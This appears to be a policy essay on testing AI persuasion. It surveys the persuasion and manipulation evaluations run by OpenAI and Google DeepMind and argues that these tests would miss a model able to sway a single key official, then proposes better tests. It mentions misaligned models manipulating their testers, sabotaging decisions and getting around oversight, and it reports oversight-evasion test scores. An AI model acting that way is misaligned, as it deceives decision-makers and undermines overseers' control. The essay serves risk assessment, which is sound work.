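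Institutions that control the most dangerous acts often check identity already. A president has to identify himself with codes to order a nuclear launch, so a perfect copy of his voice shouldn't be enough. Ordinary dealings between governments have weaker protection. The Rubio impersonator could contact foreign ministers through a messaging app, and a false warning from an ally during a crisis could do harm if a minister acted on it before calling the ally back. Ministers would normally have time for a call, which takes minutes, so the danger is greatest where people expect to decide at once.

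However, identity checks don't protect against misleading advice from a genuine source. If a minister's own AI assistant gives him a misleading answer about the border, he can't discover that by confirming where the answer came from. He has to check the claim itself, which takes longer than a phone call to verify someone's identity.

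## Check what developers' persuasion tests would catch

Fraud statistics cover only harm that has already happened, so finding out beforehand whether a new model is dangerously persuasive depends mostly on tests by AI developers and public institutes. These tests would probably catch a model that shifted average opinion much further than earlier models did, but they would probably miss one that could reliably sway a single resistant official.

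### OpenAI's test of GPT-4o

OpenAI calls its policy for severe risks the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. It rated each model from low to critical on all four, and promised not to release a model rated high until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a text test that compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall, though it did better in three of the twelve comparisons.

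In the voice test, more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close said which party they would hypothetically support. Conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human-recorded clips. A week later the effects had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips.

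OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice version low for persuasion and its text version slightly above the threshold for medium. It rated the model low on the other three risks, so the overall rating of medium was due to persuasion alone.

Comparing chatbots with humans makes these results look more reassuring than they are. A chatbot that only matches a professional writer is still far cheaper, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 8.6 points in the later British experiments.

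The voice result fits the suggestion that AI loses its advantage in speech. But GPT-4o didn't beat professional writers in text either, so the test can't show how a model that beats expert debaters in text would do in speech.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to cause at the same scale or cost with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

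OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems it poses need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one candidate, the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that persuasion could easily become impossible to stop or undo once it had started.

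OpenAI has a reasonable case for leaving out mass exposure, because a swung election would rarely kill thousands of people and voters can usually remove the winner a few years later. But a strike that a minister ordered on an AI's advice could kill thousands within hours. The criterion this key-person route fails is measurability, because nobody has a test that tracks the danger. That may be a good reason not to set a numerical threshold, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

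The second version touches on the key-person route once. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as an ability it wants to research further, and includes in it "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access or information, so this would cover a model that deceived an employee during a cyberattack.

### Google's threshold, and the other companies

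Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still labels the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably add to expected harm on a severe scale.

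A minister's office is a high-stakes context, so the definition could cover both routes. But Google DeepMind's reasoning about safeguards mostly concerns mass exposure. The company recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, because the harm would build up relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Neither reason applies when the model is used to persuade a leader who can order a strike within the hour.

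The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit the model. The safeguards for misuse apply when Google releases a model to outsiders, not when its own staff use it. The threshold would therefore not cover an unintended political slant or a model that manipulated the engineers testing it.

Google DeepMind deals with that second danger under misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists "decision sabotage" as one of three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The tests for it measure whether a model understands its own situation and can get around oversight. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its situation and 1 of 4 on getting around oversight, but these results don't show whether it could persuade an engineer to do anything.

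Other developers are divided. xAI assesses its models for harmful manipulation, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of twelve company policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the ability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

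### What the newer tests measure

Google DeepMind's method is the most detailed that any developer has published. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. In half of these chats, the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

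Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion by signing a petition, donating part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, investing a £1 bonus or exchanging a bonus for a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards, but neither had a detectable effect on donations. On investment, both changed more opinions and led more people to stake their bonus. The chatbot did worst on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on Americans may be a poor guide to how voters elsewhere would respond.

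In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by searching its conversations for manipulative language.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, funded and helped run the comparison with expert persuaders. Unlike Google DeepMind's comparison, this one measured the AI against skilled humans. Hackenburg and colleagues also reported that, among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

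| Test | Participants | What the AI competed with | Most that a participant could give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voice test | Over 3,800 | Human voices, live or recorded | Nothing |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | One-sided information cards | A £3 bonus |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 | Laypeople, debaters and canvassers | A £1 bonus |

### What these tests can and cannot detect

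A persuasion test with thousands of participants would easily detect a model that moved people by 25 points instead of 13, but smaller gains are easier to miss. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than a baseline without AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models. If a test can detect only gains of 3 points or more, five successive models could each gain 2 points without showing a significant improvement over the previous one, for a total gain of 10 points. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a set of cards, protects against this.

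A developer could combine the test result with its own records of how many users discuss politics to roughly estimate how many votes a slanted model might move. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in Google DeepMind's laboratory setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. But outside research can supply the missing quantities, as the eight-week experiment with a covertly slanted chatbot did.

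For the key-person route, the tests measure at most one of the four steps, the chance of success, and they measure it on people who had no strong reason to refuse. Even a participant who changes sides may have moved only two points, from 49 to 51 out of 100. Researchers can't raise the stakes to those a minister faces because that could cause participants real harm, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as indefensible. A model could therefore pass every current test and still be dangerous to a few people in power, or fail one and be harmless to them.

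### Tests that could come closer

Developers could easily improve their persuasion tests by looking at the spread of effects, since the key-person route depends on unusually large shifts. In the earlier example, a conversation moved 7 people in 10,000 by at least 60 points. At that rate, a test on 1,000 people would have about an even chance of including no one who moves that much. The test would need about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

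Careless answers make the problem much harder. Suppose 50 in every 10,000 people in the control group seem to move 60 points because they misread the scale, while 57 in every 10,000 seem to move that far in the persuasive group. Researchers would need about 170,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing the same people repeatedly on unrelated subjects would be more efficient, because someone who moves 60 points three times probably didn't misread the scale each time. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments already averaged about four conversations each.

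Repeated conversations could also show how trust affects persuasion. The students in Jones and colleagues' study received advice on only five questions. Researchers could instead give volunteers an assistant that answered accurately for two months, then gave one misleading answer about something harmless, such as which of two phone contracts was cheaper. The share who checked that answer would be a better guide to how a minister might treat a familiar adviser than any result from a 14-minute conversation with an unfamiliar one.

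Researchers could also raise the stakes gradually. Volunteers could be paid to guard a code word, much as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had to refuse to release an AI, and lose the fee if they reveal it. Suppose a model obtained the word from 40% of people guarding it for £1, 20% for £10 and 10% for £100. If the rate kept halving with each tenfold increase, it would be about 1% at £100,000. This extrapolation is very rough, since betraying a country is different from losing money. But a rate that hardly fell between £1 and £100 would be a strong warning.

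Drills could test people with real duties. Many organisations already send their staff fake phishing emails, and a bank could add a call in a cloned voice that asks for a payment, with any transfer blocked. Governments could run a crisis exercise in which serving officials consult an AI adviser that secretly argues for a strike. Officials know that nobody will die in an exercise, so they may give in more easily than in a real crisis. But an exercise can show whether colleagues or procedures stop a persuaded minister, which no experiment on individual volunteers can do.

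Developers can test persuasion on simulated people without hurting anyone, but a simulated minister giving in is poor evidence that a real one would. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones, which they attributed to differences in how the two groups behaved.

Of these methods, only incident reports cover real decisions with real stakes. Google DeepMind plans to update its risk assessments after release using information about incidents. This should work fairly well for harms common enough to show up in usage records, such as fraud or signs of delusion among users. But attempts to manipulate key people are rare, and victims may never realise that an adviser misled them or may have good reasons to keep quiet. Officials could report near misses confidentially, as pilots do, including cases where they nearly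 acted on an assistant's false claim. Even a few such reports about one model would be worth investigating.

Field trials with real users are much better suited to studying mass exposure than a superhuman persuader. A company could randomly give some consenting users a slightly slanted assistant and compare their opinions with other users' months later. A trial of a hundred senior officials would be too small to detect rare failures, and no government should let a company mislead its officials about real decisions.

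More realistic tests would also produce dangerous data. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow most of its transcripts to be shared, partly because transcripts labeled with how much each person's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. A record of which arguments made trained officials give in during a drill would be even more useful, so whoever ran the drill would have to protect it as carefully as a model's weights.
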